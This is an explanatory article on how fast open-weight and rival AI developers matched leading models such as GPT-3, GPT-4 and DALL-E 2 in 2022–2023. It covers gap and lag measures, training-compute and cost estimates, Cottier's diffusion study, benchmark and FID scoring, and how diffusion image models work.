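# How Fast AI Developers Caught Up with the Leaders in 2022 and 2023

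## What a capability gap is and how it is measured

Generative AI models produce text, images or other material on request. In 2022 and 2023 a few companies led the field, especially OpenAI, the San Francisco developer of ChatGPT, and others tried to match them. How long a developer's lead lasts affects how many organisations will have a new ability a year after it first appears, and how much time everyone else has to prepare for its spread.

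Published estimates of the gap differ considerably. In 2024 TIME reported that Epoch AI, a non-profit research organisation, estimated it at about one year. By October 2025 Epoch AI put the average at about three months, using a different measure. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page of short findings, gives six to seven months for cyber capabilities in autumn 2026. The estimates differ partly because they measure different things, so the terms need some care.

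### Leaders and followers

A *frontier model* is the most capable model of its kind at a given date. Most frontier models of the period were *closed models*, which outsiders could use only through the developer's service, or not at all. Many followers were *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Most studies of catching up compare the best open-weight model with the best closed one. However, a closed model can also be a follower, as Google's Gemini was.

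| Date | Model | Developer | Place in the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | DALL-E 2 | OpenAI | Closed image generator, the leader of its day |
| August 2022 | Stable Diffusion | Stability AI and academic partners | Open-weight image generator |
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT | OpenAI | Closed chatbot, running on a GPT-3.5 model |
| February 2023 | LLaMA | Meta | Language models for approved researchers; the weights soon leaked |
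| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | Closed language model, the new leader |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Meta | Open-weight language models |
| December 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B | Mistral AI | Open-weight language model from a French start-up |
| December 2023 | Gemini | Google | Closed rival to GPT-4 |

SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, describes the largest Llama 2 model as the first open model to approach the frontier. The race began earlier, with GPT-3, OpenAI's May 2020 language model.

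### What goes into a model

A model of this kind is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called *parameters*. *Pretraining* is the long, costly first stage of setting these parameters, using a very large body of text or images. During pretraining, a language model repeatedly predicts the next *token*, which is a word or a piece of one, and after each batch of predictions the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the predictions. *Fine-tuning* is further, much cheaper training of the pretrained model on a smaller set of examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) write that fine-tuning usually uses thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. GPT-3's pretraining used 300 billion tokens. A follower who obtains another developer's pretrained parameters can therefore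 avoid most of the cost of training.

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. The standard approximation is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, arrived at the 6 by counting. To process one token, the model multiplies each parameter by some number and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, costs about twice as much, so four more. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and the formula gives

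$$6 \times (175 \times 10^{9}) \times (300 \times 10^{9}) \approx 3.15 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOP}.$$

Brown and colleagues started from a more exact 174.6 billion parameters and calculated $3.14 \times 10^{23}$ operations. A machine performing $10^{15}$ operations per second would take about ten years to do that many.

The approximation leaves out some computation that grows with the length of text the model processes at once. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, this would add only about 1.4 percent for GPT-3. Mixture-of-experts models such as Mixtral use only some of their parameters for each token, so $N$ should count only the active ones. For example, *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, includes Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and was trained on 17 trillion tokens. That comes to $1.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, and counting all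 400 billion parameters would make the figure thirty times too high.

The amount of compute used to train a model is an unreliable guide to its capability. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model released in December 2024, used about a sixth as much training compute as GPT-4. It still scores higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one number.

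### A gap in score and a lag in time

A *capability gap* is the difference in score between a leading model and a follower on the same test at the same date. A *lag* is the time between when a leading model first reaches a score and when a follower first reaches it. On a chart of score against date, the gap is the vertical distance between the best leader's curve and the best follower's, and the lag is the horizontal distance. Epoch AI calculated both this way in 2025.

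A follower's lag in time and its gap in score can move in opposite directions. Suppose a test is scored from 0 to 100, and the leader reaches 40 in January of year one. A follower reaches 40 twelve months later, when the leader is at 50, so the lag is 12 months and the gap is 10 points. The leader then speeds up, reaching 60 in September of year two and 85 in March of year three. The follower reaches 60 that same March, so the lag has halved to 6 months but the gap has grown to 25 points.

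What connects the two numbers is the leader's speed:

$$\text{gap} = \text{lag} \times \text{the leader's average progress per month during the lag}.$$

The leader gained 0.83 points a month in the first case and about 4.2 in the second. Near the ceiling of a test, by contrast, a follower can be far behind in time but close in score. If the leader rises from 95 to 97 over two years, a follower who reaches 95 at the end of that period is 24 months late but only 2 points short.

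A gap can sound different in months than in points, as a real case from June 2026 shows. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, another composite of many tests. The open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51, level with GPT-5.4, a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at that date, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. GLM-5.2 was therefore about three and a half months behind the closed models in time and nine points behind the best of them in score.

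Release dates alone can also hide differences between models of the same age. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of the models that academic papers test, gives the example of Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on the same day. Their ECI scores in Epoch AI's 2025 table are more than six points apart.

### Timing a lag with thresholds

The threshold method is a common way to convert scores into lags. The analyst picks a series of scores on one test, say every five points, and measures the time between the first closed model reaching each score and the first open-weight model reaching it. Each score that both kinds of model have reached gives one measurement of the lag.

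The analyst has to discard some of these measurements. If the same two models set the gap at several thresholds on one test, because each passed them all in a single release, the analyst counts the pair once. If nobody ran an important model on the test, the first model recorded as passing a threshold may not be the true first, so the gap measured there is of little use. Luck also biases the results. The first model to pass a threshold is often one whose score came out a bit high by chance, and this favours whichever side entered more models.

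For example, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model to work through a problem at length before answering, on 12 September 2024. It crossed thresholds on several tests that no earlier model had reached. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that crossed several of the same thresholds, on 20 January 2025. The gap on those shared thresholds was 130 days, or about 4.3 months.

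A lag can be dated in two ways. A *backward-looking lag* is dated to the follower's release and measures how old the leader's result was when the follower matched it. A *forward-looking lag* is dated to the leader's release and measures how long a follower took to match that model. R1 matched o1-preview's results after 4.3 months, so the lag is 4.3 months by either method, but it is dated January 2025 when looking backward and September 2024 when looking forward.

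Whether lags are dated by the leader's release or the follower's matters most for recent models. Followers have not yet matched the newest leaders, so those lags can't be measured yet. Averaging only the completed lags by the leader's date includes the quick matches and leaves out the slow ones, which makes recent lags look shorter than they will turn out to be. Dating by the follower's release avoids this problem, but it doesn't directly show how long today's leader will stay ahead.

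Deciding whether a follower has matched a leader requires judgement. Epoch AI counted a follower as caught up when the difference in scores was not statistically significant, so it treated DeepSeek-V2, at 125 on the ECI, as level with GPT-4, at 126. Catching up can also be partial. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* describes R1, released four months after o1-preview, as the first really capable open reasoning model, but finds that it did not fully catch up on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning programming tasks. The 4.3-month gap therefore applies only to the scores that R1 reached.

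All of these measures use release dates rather than the dates when training ended. Developers test and adjust a model before release, and may hold it back for other reasons. OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, according to Epoch AI's model table. Measuring from the announcement would make another developer's lag behind o3 almost four months longer, and training had ended even earlier. Epoch AI also cautions that leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models. A leader may therefore be further ahead than the lag between releases suggests. The lag can also overstate the lead if the follower delays its own release.

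### Three yardsticks

Gaps and lags both presuppose a score, and the cases of 2022 and 2023 rest on three kinds.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers, and the score is usually accuracy, the share of tasks the model gets right. A comparison between models means little unless they were tested under the same conditions. GPT-3's score on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, varied by about 14 points depending only on how many worked examples the prompt contained. Brown and colleagues measured 76.2 percent with no examples, 72.5 percent with one and 86.4 percent with several.

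The most important weakness here is contamination, which occurs when test questions end up in the training data, by accident or on purpose. RedMonk (2026), an industry analyst firm, lists it among the reasons for distrusting benchmarks but still calls them "the least worst method" of comparing models. Brown and colleagues tried to remove test questions from GPT-3's training data, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. They judged the effect small on most tests and flagged or withheld the doubtful results. Contamination can make a follower look quicker than it was, because a public test has usually been on the web for longer when the follower collects its data than when the leader did.

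**Human preference and Elo scores.** People look at two models' outputs for the same request and choose the better one. An *Elo score* turns many such choices into a rating, by a method that Arpad Elo devised for chess players. If models A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the share of comparisons that A should win is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

Only the difference between two models' ratings matters, and it determines how often each is expected to win. A model is expected to win 50 percent of comparisons against an equally rated model, 64 percent with a 100-point lead and 91 percent with a 400-point lead. After each comparison, the winner takes points from the loser, and it takes more for an upset. With a typical setting, the winner gains 16 points if the two models were rated equally and 29 if it was rated 400 points lower.

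People disagree about which output is better. In *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), trained annotators compared pairs of generated images, and two annotators agreed on about 65 percent of pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. A small Elo lead therefore takes many votes to establish, and may still reflect who voted.

**Automatic image scores.** Before human votes became common, developers of image generators mostly reported the *Fréchet Inception Distance* (FID), which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced. The calculation starts with a set of real images and a set of generated ones. A program passes both through Inception, a network that other researchers had trained to recognise objects in photographs, and stops before the final answer, so that each image becomes a long list of numbers, its features.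 For each set it then computes the mean $\mu$ of the features and their covariance $\Sigma$, which records how they vary together. With 1 for the real set, 2 for the generated set and $\operatorname{tr}$ for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries,

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma_1 + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma_2 - 2\operatorname{tr}\sqrt{\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2}.$$

With only one feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the two means plus the squared difference between the two standard deviations. Lower is better, and identical statistics give zero. The formula treats each set of features as a bell curve. Wu (2026), in *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances*, traces the underlying idea to a 1957 paper by the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet.

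FID detects gross damage to images. Heusel and colleagues showed that it rose steadily as they added blur, noise or black rectangles. But it can disagree with human judgement. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) lowered FID substantially without improving the pictures, by matching the mix of object categories in the generated set to the mix in the real one. Xu and colleagues ranked six image generators by human preference and by FID, and found a rank correlation of 0.09, which is close to none. Openjourney, the generator that people liked best, came fifth on FID. The exact correlation deserves little weight, because there were only six models and the paper's own authors were the judges. Still, the mismatch is unsurprising, because the formula for FID doesn't include the text of the request.

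## GPT-3 and the two years it took to reproduce, 2020–2022

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020 as a closed model. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which Ben Cottier wrote for the think tank Rethink Priorities, is the fullest account of how other developers caught up. It is based on research done mostly between April and August 2022. By Cottier's count, seven months passed before anyone trained a better model, and 23 months before anyone released an equally good one. These lags are the baseline for the 2022 and 2023 cases, but both depend heavily on what one counts.

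### How Cottier studied the followers

Cottier wrote case studies of nine language models, including GPT-3. He used public sources and interviewed or emailed about 30 experts, of whom about 17 had worked on large language models. He called a model "GPT-3-like" if it was a dense network (one that uses all its parameters for every token), learned by predicting the next token, and used at least $10^{23}$ FLOP of training compute, about a third of GPT-3's. Seven of the nine models qualified. In a companion post, *Background for "Understanding the diffusion of large language models"*, he concedes that compute is a flawed proxy for capability, since a developer can waste any amount of it, but thinks it is good enough for large pretrained language models.

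Cottier looked at four ways a model can spread. In open publication, the developer publishes the model or lets someone else do so. In replication, another developer trains a copy from scratch with the same architecture, and Cottier counted this as a success if the copy scored within 2 percent of the original. In incremental research, a developer makes a small change to an existing method and gets a comparable or better model. In multiple discovery, two groups have the same idea independently. He left out leaks and espionage, which did not seem to have played a part so far.

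Until May 2022, other developers produced GPT-3-like models through incremental research. For example, DeepMind's Gopher and Google's PaLM were larger than GPT-3, and Jurassic-1-Jumbo, from the Israeli start-up AI21 Labs, had a larger token vocabulary. Cottier guesses that a new record or a new language wins a developer more attention than a faithful copy does. He thinks independent discovery mattered little, because no other developer announced a GPT-3-like model for a year. He estimates that without OpenAI's papers, another developer would have needed six more months to build one, with a 90 percent interval of 1 to 18 months.

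As that interval suggests, much of the study is one person's judgement. Many of the estimates span a factor of ten, all nine models belong to one family, and Cottier warns that a counterexample might overturn some of his conclusions. The publication dates and test scores are reliable, but the costs are much less certain, and the estimates of what would have happened without GPT-3 are closer to informed guesses.

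### Seven months to a better model

DeepMind, the London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, trained Gopher, the first model that Cottier considers better than GPT-3. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) reports that Gopher has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, as many as GPT-3. The $6ND$ formula gives a training compute of $5.0 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, 1.6 times GPT-3's. Gopher beat the best earlier language model on 100 of the 124 tasks with comparable results. It scored 60.0 percent on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, where GPT-3 had scored 43.9 percent. It made little or no progress in mathematics, scoring 23.7 percent on the high-school mathematics exam, slightly less than random guessing would earn.

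Rae and colleagues date DeepMind's Gopher model to December 2020 but published their paper in December 2021. Cottier estimates that DeepMind could have published nine months sooner, and that OpenAI could have published GPT-3 four months sooner. Both developers seem to have waited partly to delay wide access to a powerful model.

The delay also misled forecasters. In September 2021, competitive forecasters expected the best MMLU score to be 57.1 percent in June 2022 and 63.4 percent in June 2023, according to Rae and colleagues. Gopher, which scored 60.0 percent, had finished training nine months before those forecasts.

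Cottier's seven months run from GPT-3's publication to the end of Gopher's training, so they mix two kinds of date. His low-confidence guess is that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 about seven months before publishing it, and he dates the end of OPT-175B's training to January 2022. With these dates one can measure both followers in the same way:

| Measured from | Measured to | Gopher | OPT-175B |
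|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's publication | end of the follower's training | 7 months | about 20 months |
| GPT-3's publication | the follower's publication | about 18 months | 23 months |
| end of GPT-3's training | end of the follower's training | about 14 months | about 27 months |

Cottier's headline figures place Gopher 16 months before OPT-175B, but it was published only five months earlier. Gopher may also not have been the first model to outperform GPT-3. AI21 Labs announced Jurassic-1-Jumbo in August 2021, 15 months after GPT-3. Rae and colleagues write that Jurassic-1-Jumbo generally outperformed GPT-3, though Cottier rated the two as similar.

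### Twenty-three months to a released copy

*OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes a family of models of up to 175 billion parameters that Meta built to roughly match GPT-3 in size and performance. The team used GPT-3's prompts and tried to recreate its test conditions. When the prompts contained no worked examples, OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on 10 tasks and did worse on 3. Some of the shortfall may come from the testing, because the team could not reproduce GPT-3's published results on MultiRC, a reading test, even when they ran GPT-3 itself through OpenAI's service.

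Cottier calculated that OPT-175B's accuracy was on average about 2 percent worse than GPT-3's across 14 benchmarks, which only just met his threshold for a successful replication. In January 2023 he added a correction, writing that OPT-175B and BLOOM, another model he had rated as similar to GPT-3, were very likely significantly worse than GPT-3 overall. If the correction is right, nobody had released a model as good as GPT-3 by May 2022, and reproducing it took at least 23 months.

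OPT-175B was also "released" only in a loose sense. Meta let anyone download the versions with up to 66 billion parameters, but researchers had to apply for the 175-billion-parameter model. Cottier estimated that hundreds to thousands of them could get it. BLOOM, which anyone could download, came out in July 2022, about 26 months after GPT-3. It was developed by BigScience, an open collaboration that the AI company Hugging Face started with French state research agencies. In August 2022 Tsinghua University and the Chinese start-up Zhipu AI announced GLM-130B, but users needed approval to download its weights. Its developers reported that it beat GPT-3 by about one point on MMLU and four on LAMBADA. Cottier thought it was probably better than GPT-3, even allowing for some cherry-picking.

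As of 15 November 2022, he was 90 percent confident that no model anyone could download for free was clearly better than GPT-3. By this stricter standard, the lag had passed 29 months and was still growing.

Gopher's lag was shorter than OPT's partly because DeepMind started earlier. Geoffrey Irving, the Gopher paper's last author, moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019. He told Cottier that DeepMind began scaling up language models soon afterwards, and that GPT-3 then "did add an organizational push". Meta began much later. Cottier estimates that OPT-175B took only 78 days to produce, so most of the 23 months had passed before the project started. About four months then passed between the end of training and publication.

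DeepMind also didn't have to release Gopher for it to count as better than GPT-3. For almost two years, no developer that could afford to train a copy of GPT-3 was willing to give it away.

### What the copy cost

Cottier estimated what each developer spent. The brackets hold his 90 percent intervals.

| | GPT-3 (May 2020) | OPT-175B (May 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run, millions of US dollars | 12 (5–33) | 1.7 (1.5–2.3) |
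| All compute, including experiments and failed runs, millions of US dollars | 49 (15–130) | 6 (4–10) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The figures for all compute add little independent evidence. Cottier got them by multiplying the figures for the final run by two to five, a factor he based on his own intuition and one expert's opinion.

Cottier's cost estimate for OPT-175B's final training run holds up well. *LLaMA* (2023), Meta's paper on its next family of language models, lists 809,472 chip-hours for OPT-175B, or 34 days on the 992 Nvidia A100 chips that Zhang and colleagues used. In 2022 Google Cloud rented out an A100 for about $2.93 an hour, or 37 percent less with a one-year commitment. At those rates the run would have cost between $1.5 million and $2.4 million, almost exactly Cottier's interval. His estimate for GPT-3 is much less precise. The extremes of his two intervals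 imply that the cost could have fallen by a factor of anywhere from 2 to 22 between GPT-3 and OPT-175B, and his "roughly seven times cheaper" is a best guess within that range.

Zhang and colleagues report that OPT-175B had one seventh of GPT-3's carbon footprint, but only part of that reduction came from using less energy. *BLOOM* (2022) gives the energy use as 1,287 megawatt-hours for GPT-3 and 324 for OPT-175B, a fourfold fall. The rest of the carbon saving came from cleaner electricity.

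Most of the fall in cost came from better chips and better use of them. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Nvidia's V100, which can perform at most 125 trillion operations per second. The A100 can perform 312 trillion, 2.5 times as many, and rents for a similar price. Developers never reach the maximum, because chips spend time waiting for data from one another. Zhang and colleagues reached 147 trillion operations per second, 47 percent of the A100's maximum. GPT-3's training reportedly reached 21 percent of the V100's, so utilization improved by a factor of 2.2. Together, the two improvements cut the cost by a factor of 5.6, which accounts for most of the sevenfold fall.

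Developers used the chips better partly because of published know-how. In April 2021 a team that included Nvidia researchers published methods for dividing the training of one model among thousands of chips, and the accompanying free software, Megatron-LM, became part of OPT's code. But the A100 also has more than twice the memory of the V100, so developers can spread a model over fewer chips and reduce the time chips spend waiting. Nobody can cleanly separate the effect of the hardware from that of the know-how. Cottier also cautions that developers may not all measure utilisation in the same way.

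Another saving came too late for OPT-175B. In March 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a new scaling rule along with a model called Chinchilla. Their formula predicts a model's loss $L$, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from its parameters $N$ and training tokens $D$:

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

For GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the formula gives a loss of about 2.00. About four fifths of the reducible part, the 0.31 above 1.69, comes from the third term, which means that GPT-3 was too large for the amount of text it learned from. Cottier searched for the cheapest combination with the same loss and found 15 billion parameters and 1.17 trillion tokens. This needs

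$$6 \times (15 \times 10^{9}) \times (1.17 \times 10^{12}) \approx 1.05 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOP},$$

a third of GPT-3's compute. A model of that size is also easier to train and cheaper to run. Equal loss does not guarantee equal scores on particular tests, so the factor of three is approximate. It applies to anyone copying GPT-3 after March 2022 and explains none of the fall from 12 million dollars to 1.7 million.

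### What slowed followers down

Cottier ranks access to compute as the main obstacle. He estimates that, for an average project, compute cost 16 times as much as salaries (interval 3 to 81) and 31 times as much as collecting the raw training text (interval 7 to 97). He was 85 percent confident that every GPT-3-like model publicly known at the time of his research had come from an AI company with more than $10 million in capital, or from a collaboration with one.

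The clearest case of a group held back by compute is EleutherAI, an independent research collective that formed to replicate GPT-3. In February 2022 it released GPT-NeoX-20B, a 20-billion-parameter model that used less than a third of GPT-3's training compute and performed significantly worse. Sid Black, the model's main developer, told Cottier that the team lacked compute more than talent, and estimated a 40 to 50 percent chance that it had enough talent to build a full-sized model. Cottier suspected that this was overconfident, because the team never faced the problems of a larger training run.

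Those problems are considerable, which is why he ranks expertise second. During two months of training OPT-175B, hardware failures forced Zhang and colleagues to restart the run by hand at least 35 times and replace more than 100 machines. The loss also suddenly diverged several times, so the team went back to an earlier saved copy of the model, lowered the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) and continued from there. A group without engineers who can diagnose such failures could spend millions of dollars on an unusable model.

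Money can make up for some missing experience. Cottier built a simple model of this trade-off. At full speed and the standard rent, the A100 time for GPT-3's training would cost about 0.82 million dollars. The total budget $B$, in millions of dollars, is then

$$B = 0.82 \times \frac{K \times P}{U},$$

where $K$ is all compute divided by the compute of the final run, $P$ is the price the developer pays as a share of the standard rent, and $U$ is the share of the chips' maximum speed that it reaches. A top laboratory with its own chips might manage $K = 2$, $P = 0.3$ and $U = 0.5$, which gives about 1 million dollars. A less experienced team that rents its chips might have $K = 5$, $P = 0.63$ and $U = 0.3$, which gives 8.6 million. Allowing for uncertainty, Cottier concluded that with 2 million dollars only the top three to seven laboratories could have replicated GPT-3 by May 2022, while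 with 10 million, four people with two years of combined experience might have done it.

EleutherAI didn't manage to reproduce GPT-3 because of the cost of compute, but that cost doesn't explain why Meta waited until late 2021 to start a project that took 11 weeks and a few million dollars.

### What sped them up

Cottier ranks publicity as the factor that most sped up efforts to reproduce GPT-3. OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper without the blog post that usually accompanied its major results. Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1 to 2 percent of their later peak until 11 July 2020, then reached that peak within two weeks as early users of OpenAI's service posted examples of GPT-3 writing working software.

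Second, sponsors provided compute. The cloud company CoreWeave gave EleutherAI free use of its chips, partly to test them, and French research agencies provided about 3 million euros' worth of supercomputer time for BLOOM. Third, developers had open tools. The developers of OPT-175B, GPT-NeoX-20B, BLOOM and Jurassic-1-Jumbo all used Megatron-LM.

Cottier calls the combined effect of such materials a *diffusion cascade*. Even if a developer keeps its model closed, the spread of datasets, smaller models, software and details of methods helps others build an equivalent. Zhang and colleagues, for example, trained OPT-175B partly on the Pile, a dataset that EleutherAI had assembled because no public one was large enough for its own project. They also took starting values from the Megatron-LM code and largely copied the settings that OpenAI had published for GPT-3. They then released their training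 code and a logbook of what had gone wrong, for the next team to use.

Cottier tried to estimate how much parts of the cascade helped followers. Knowing a model's published settings saves a follower about 8 percent of the compute it would otherwise need (interval 1 to 20 percent). The lack of open training code delayed GPT-NeoX-20B by about two months but OPT-175B by only about two weeks, because Meta had more engineers to write their own. For a large company, a missing tool therefore accounted for only weeks of a lag of nearly two years. Small groups benefited more from the cascade but still lacked the chips.

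### Google and DeepMind had the means

Cottier argues that Google and DeepMind already had the chips, engineers and data for a model like GPT-3, and lacked only the insight that such models were so useful and improved so predictably with scale. Once GPT-3 had shown this, DeepMind built Gopher and Chinchilla, and Google built PaLM. Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 brought this work forward by six months at both companies, with an interval of 1 to 18 months.

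Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, said that laboratories like Google "clearly had the resources" even before OpenAI did, but that she was unsure whether they would have made it a priority. Her doubt is consistent with the timing, since Google took about 18 months to train a model better than GPT-3 despite having more computing power than almost anyone.

There is some evidence that the delay was not simply due to a lack of insight. Kaplan and colleagues had published their scaling laws in January 2020, four months before GPT-3 appeared, so anyone could read that larger models would predict text better. Turc found GPT-3 impressive as engineering but not surprising. According to Irving, DeepMind was already scaling up. Cottier himself allows that researchers at DeepMind may have known as much as those at OpenAI and simply been less willing to bet on it.

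However, the scaling laws predicted only a lower loss, not which useful abilities would come with it. Those abilities remained hard to predict even after GPT-3. When Rae and colleagues compared Gopher with their models of up to 7.1 billion parameters, Gopher scored more than 25 percent better on about half of 152 tasks and no better on 16. So Google and DeepMind seem to have lacked confidence that the expense would be worthwhile. GPT-3's results gave them that confidence, and OpenAI could not have published the results without doing so.

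### The forecast of more secrecy

Cottier was 70 percent confident that Google, DeepMind and OpenAI, then the three leading developers of language models, would on average publish less about their results than in the previous three years. He reasoned that as models became more capable, the developers would have more reason to protect their lead and commercial secrets, avoid attracting regulation and prevent misuse.

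OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 fits the forecast. The company withheld the model's size, training compute, hardware and dataset, citing competition and safety. One developer's decision can't settle a forecast about the average of three, but it was a sharp break with earlier practice. In all of Cottier's case studies, including GPT-3, the developers had published the architecture, training process and settings. Developers who wanted to match GPT-4 lacked the kind of detail that had allowed Meta to copy most of GPT-3's settings from OpenAI's paper.

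## Image generators from DALL-E 2 to DALL-E 3, 2022–2023

Image generators spread much faster than GPT-3 had. OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 in April 2022, and by August anyone with a reasonably powerful home graphics card could run a rival, Stable Diffusion, for free. Developers also overtook each other quickly. Google described a stronger model, Imagen, in May 2022 but did not release it. In July 2023 Stability AI released SDXL, a larger Stable Diffusion, and in October OpenAI released DALL-E 3.

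Open-weight models came close to DALL-E 2 in visual quality within months, but they took more than a year to match its *prompt following*, which is how exactly an image matches the objects, attributes and relations in the request. DALL-E 3 then moved well ahead again.

### The first scores

Most FID scores that developers reported in 2022 used captions from COCO, a public collection of captioned photographs. None of these four models had trained on COCO itself.

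| Paper published | Model | Developer | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | GLIDE | OpenAI | 12.24 |
| December 2021 | Latent diffusion | Universities of Munich and Heidelberg | 12.63 |
| April 2022 | DALL-E 2 | OpenAI | 10.39 |
| May 2022 | Imagen | Google | 7.27 |

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced latent diffusion, the method behind Stable Diffusion. The researchers were about level with OpenAI four months before DALL-E 2 appeared, and their model had 1.45 billion parameters, compared with the 6 billion the paper lists for OpenAI's GLIDE. Stable Diffusion came out four months after DALL-E 2, but its developers built on this earlier work.

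Imagen wasn't a response to DALL-E 2 either. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan et al., 2022) calls DALL-E 2 "concurrent work", and the month between the two announcements would have been too short to build a rival. Three groups were working on similar methods at the same time, so the early lags are short by any measure.

The FID scores are only moderately reliable. Each developer measured its own model, and the papers sometimes give different scores for the same older model. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, the DALL-E 2 paper (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022), lists an FID of about 28 for the original DALL-E of 2021, while Saharia and colleagues list 17.89. That difference is larger than the whole spread in the table.

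Google also had human raters compare the models on DrawBench, a set of 200 difficult prompts that Saharia and colleagues wrote in 11 categories, such as colours, counting, spatial relations and misspelled words. Raters saw eight images from each of two models and chose the better set. They preferred Imagen to DALL-E 2 by a clear margin, both for image quality and for matching the prompt. Google wrote the prompts and ran the test, so it was an interested party, but the result agrees with the FID scores.

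Google published the method but did not release the model. Saharia and colleagues gave several reasons, including its possible use for harassment and misinformation and the social stereotypes in its images. They were also worried about the training data, part of which came from LAION-400M, a public dataset of web images and captions in which an audit had found pornography and racist slurs.

### How diffusion works

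All four models in the table are *diffusion models*, which learn to remove noise from pictures and then make new pictures by starting from pure noise.

Training begins with a real picture $x_0$, stored as a long list of numbers. The program mixes in random noise $\epsilon$. In the notation of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Text-to-image Diffusion Models in Generative AI*, the picture after $t$ steps of added noise is

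$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\bar{\alpha}_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ grows. When it reaches 0.25, for example, the program has multiplied the picture by 0.5 and the noise by 0.87, and only the rough outlines remain visible. The network receives the noisy picture, the step number and the caption $y$, and predicts the noise. Training adjusts its parameters to reduce the squared error

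$$\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, y) \rVert^2.$$

To generate a picture, the program starts with the user's caption and random numbers, called noise. The network predicts the noise, the program removes part of it, and the network predicts again from the slightly cleaner result. After tens or hundreds of rounds, a picture remains. Because the starting noise is random, the same caption gives a different picture each time.

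A trick called *classifier-free guidance* makes the picture fit the caption better. In each round the network makes one prediction with the caption and one without it, and the program exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_{\text{without}} + w\,(\epsilon_{\text{with}} - \epsilon_{\text{without}}).$$

A weight $w$ of 1 means no exaggeration. Rombach and colleagues used 1.5, which improved their FID from 23.31 to 12.63. Without this one published trick, latent diffusion would have scored far worse than GLIDE. Large weights produce unnatural, oversaturated pictures, so Saharia and colleagues had to develop a correction.

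The models differ mostly in how they represent the caption. DALL-E 2 relies on CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI had trained to give an image and its caption similar lists of numbers. One part of DALL-E 2 turns the caption into the CLIP numbers of a plausible image, and a second part draws an image to fit them. Ramesh and colleagues found that this design made the pictures more varied but led DALL-E 2 to mix up attributes, so it often got the colours wrong when asked for a red cube on top of a blue cube. They suspected that CLIP's numbers record which objects and colours are present but not which colour belongs to which object. DALL-E 2 also struggled to write legible words.

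OpenAI's raters found that DALL-E 2, the new leader, was slightly worse at following prompts than GLIDE, the model it replaced. They chose DALL-E 2 as the more varied model 70.5 percent of the time, but as the better match to the caption only 45.3 percent of the time.

Imagen used T5-XXL, a language model with 4.6 billion parameters that had been trained only on text. Saharia and colleagues kept it fixed and trained only the image part. On DrawBench, raters preferred the version with T5-XXL to one with CLIP in all 11 categories. Enlarging the language model also helped more than enlarging the image model. Other developers could use the published method to improve prompt following more than a year before DALL-E 3 came out.

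### Diffusion on a compressed picture

Diffusion is expensive because the network has to process the whole picture in every round. A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels has three values per pixel, one each for red, green and blue, which makes

$$512 \times 512 \times 3 = 786{,}432 \text{ values}.$$

Most of the pixel values in an image record fine texture that people barely notice. DALL-E 2 and Imagen save some computation by first generating an image of only 64 by 64 pixels, which two further diffusion models then enlarge to 1,024 by 1,024. Ramesh and colleagues attribute DALL-E 2's lack of detail in complex scenes to the small first image.

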